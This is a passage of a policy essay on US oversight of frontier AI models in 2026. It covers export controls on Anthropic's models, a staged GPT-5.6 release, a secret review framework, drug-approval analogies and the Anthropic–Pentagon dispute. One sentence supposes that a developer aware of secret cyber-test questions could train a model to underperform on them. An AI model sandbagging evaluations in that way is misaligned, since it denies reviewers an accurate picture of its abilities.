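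Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on procedures for these models and future ones. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised designated officials early access to later models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security. Cooperation that the June order had called voluntary was now one of the conditions for Anthropic to stay on the market.

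### GPT-5.6 and the permission nobody granted

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to release the model to a small group first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 companies a preview. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

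In its announcement, OpenAI put this more gently, writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It added that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including people defending against cyberattacks. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later.

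A White House official denied that the government had approved the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This was probably correct as a description of the law. It also meant that the government took no responsibility for the delay or for ending it, while OpenAI attributed the delay to the government. Neither side has published what CAISI found or what result would have delayed the release further.

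OpenAI could in principle have refused, but two weeks earlier it had seen Anthropic lose two products. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls an implicit threat to every later frontier model. In the fallback model, the letter to Anthropic had made the consequences of refusing look much worse, even if nobody at the White House intended this. There is no public evidence that an official threatened OpenAI. The company said it had agreed because this was the best route to a broad release, which fits either explanation.

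| | Framework under the June order | Anthropic's withdrawal | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The NSA director sets the threshold; the developer decides on release | Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
| Test | Classified assessment of cyber abilities | No published standard | No published standard |
| Record | Assessments go to developers "as appropriate" | A letter without detailed reasons, which Bloomberg published | OpenAI's announcement, but no government findings |
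| Appeal | None under the order | Negotiation, or a difficult lawsuit | None, since officially there was only a request |

### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration wanted to move quickly without building a regulator. In his order, Trump promises to get the best and most secure technology into use rapidly, and criticises the "overly burdensome regulation" of the past. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a post in which the White House insisted that the government was not overseeing AI models, because oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Agencies could write a voluntary framework in two months, whereas Congress might have taken years to pass a licensing law.

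The need for speed was also the best argument for the letter of 12 June. If Sacks was right about the danger, weeks of public consultation would have given attackers time to use the technique. But while urgency can explain why officials acted before giving reasons, it doesn't explain why, three weeks later, the government still hadn't published the evidence or a standard for future cases.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the cyber tests secret as well. A detailed hacking test could give attackers ideas, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. The framework itself, however, is unclassified. Speaking of unclassified documents in general, an official told The Next Web that their status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

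Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would get the details of the framework. In September, Axios reported that companies had sent comments on a draft and were now essentially relying on memory, so even they may not have had a copy to consult. Industry sources told Semafor that firms outside the group might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four federal agencies over the missing details, including the legal authority for the reviews.

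The framework was still unpublished in October, when the legal site Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis by the think tank's vice president for technology policy (Conner, 2026). Conner described a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covered, who could see the framework, and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

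The complaint also comes from the political right. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

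"Licensing" describes the events of June and July fairly well, since one company needed a licence to serve its foreign users and another waited for officials to finish testing. It is harder to judge whether the word describes the system since August, because the public doesn't know if participating developers still wait for approval. Conner worries about favouritism. In the think tank's article, he imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the Democrats might never learn of it under a secret procedure.

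Keeping the procedure secret also hides which questions reviewers ask, and so who controls their agenda. In September, Axios's sources said that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The drafters may have discussed public reporting and rejected it, which would be a decision that critics could dispute. They may instead have left it out because a company asked them to, which would be closer to suppression, or because nobody thought of it, which would be an oversight. The companies' comments on the draft would help to show which of these happened. Publishing those comments, or the names and deadlines in the procedure, would not help hackers.

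The assessors OpenAI has let in under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence may fill some of the gap. But they examine the company, and their reports won't cover what federal officials asked or why they were satisfied.

### What silence means after 30 days

If the regulator doesn't respond, American drug law generally allows a company to test a new drug on people but not to sell it. To run a trial, the company files its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may normally begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's approval, so the drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its target date.

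The second rule used to resemble the first. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days if the FDA raised no objection, though the agency could extend the period. In September 1960, an application for the sedative thalidomide reached Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer. She kept finding the application incomplete and asking for more evidence, and each time the 60 days started again. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. A less stubborn reviewer, or one with more applications to review, could have let thalidomide onto the market by doing nothing. In 1962, Congress changed the rule to require the FDA's approval before a company could sell a new drug.

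On paper, the 2026 framework resembles the rule for trials. The June order doesn't state what happens when the 30 days end, but it rules out compulsory clearance, so a developer that hears nothing may go ahead. Unlike the trial rule, the framework gives reviewers no power to impose a hold. If they find something alarming on day 29, they must either ask the developer to wait or use another law, as Commerce did on 12 June.

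In practice, the first case looked more like drug approval. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the public for 13 days and released it after the government finished testing. The order doesn't limit the time between the preview and the public release, so the wait could have lasted much longer without breaking the 30-day limit.

The difference between the drug rules makes sense because a trial exposes relatively few people, who have agreed to take part and whom doctors watch closely. A preview for 20 companies is somewhat similar, while a release to hundreds of millions of users is more like putting a drug on sale. By that comparison, a preview could reasonably go ahead if the reviewers didn't respond, but the public release of a model with dangerous abilities would need explicit approval. Slow reviews would then delay releases, so CAISI would need enough staff to answer on time. Drug companies accept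 waits of many months, but some AI models would go through several generations in that time.

The clinical hold also shows that a regulator can act fast and still leave a record. The FDA can stop a trial with a phone call, but it must send the company a written explanation within 30 days. The company can reply and, if the disagreement continues, go to more senior officials. A similar rule would have let Commerce act on the evening of 12 June and required it to explain by mid-July what Fable could do that GPT-5.5 couldn't. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further. Its proposal would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and access to the courts, and might let Congress overrule him.

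### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By the time of the June letter, Anthropic had been fighting another part of the government for four months. It had been negotiating with the Defense Department over the use of Claude on classified systems. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement, while the department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed in February, the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after Anthropic's attempt to negotiate.

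The contract raised a public question about how far the government should go in using AI to watch its own citizens or to kill without a human decision. Congress could have set specific limits on these uses but had not. A Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. The department and its suppliers settled the question in practice by bargaining, which makes it a nondecision by Congress in the broad sense.

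The Pentagon made a serious argument that elected governments should decide what their armed forces may do, and that a software company shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a supplier is normally free to decline work. Both positions leave the public out of the decision. If Anthropic had won, its managers would have set the limit, and their successors could have dropped it in the next contract. The Pentagon's position leaves the limit to existing law, much of which Congress wrote before anyone could use a language model to sift millions of people's records.

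The courts have considered only how the department treated Anthropic. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related one. According to the Center for American Progress, the dispute was still going on in August. Even a final ruling for Anthropic would not decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance.

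The quarrel also makes the June letter harder to interpret. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts are consistent with retaliation but don't prove it. The letter came from the Commerce Department rather than the Pentagon, and Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks. The White House also sought limits on GPT-5.6, whose developer was on good terms with the Pentagon. If Commerce had recorded why it treated Fable differently from GPT-5.5, a court or a congressional committee could check whether the reason was the model or the company.
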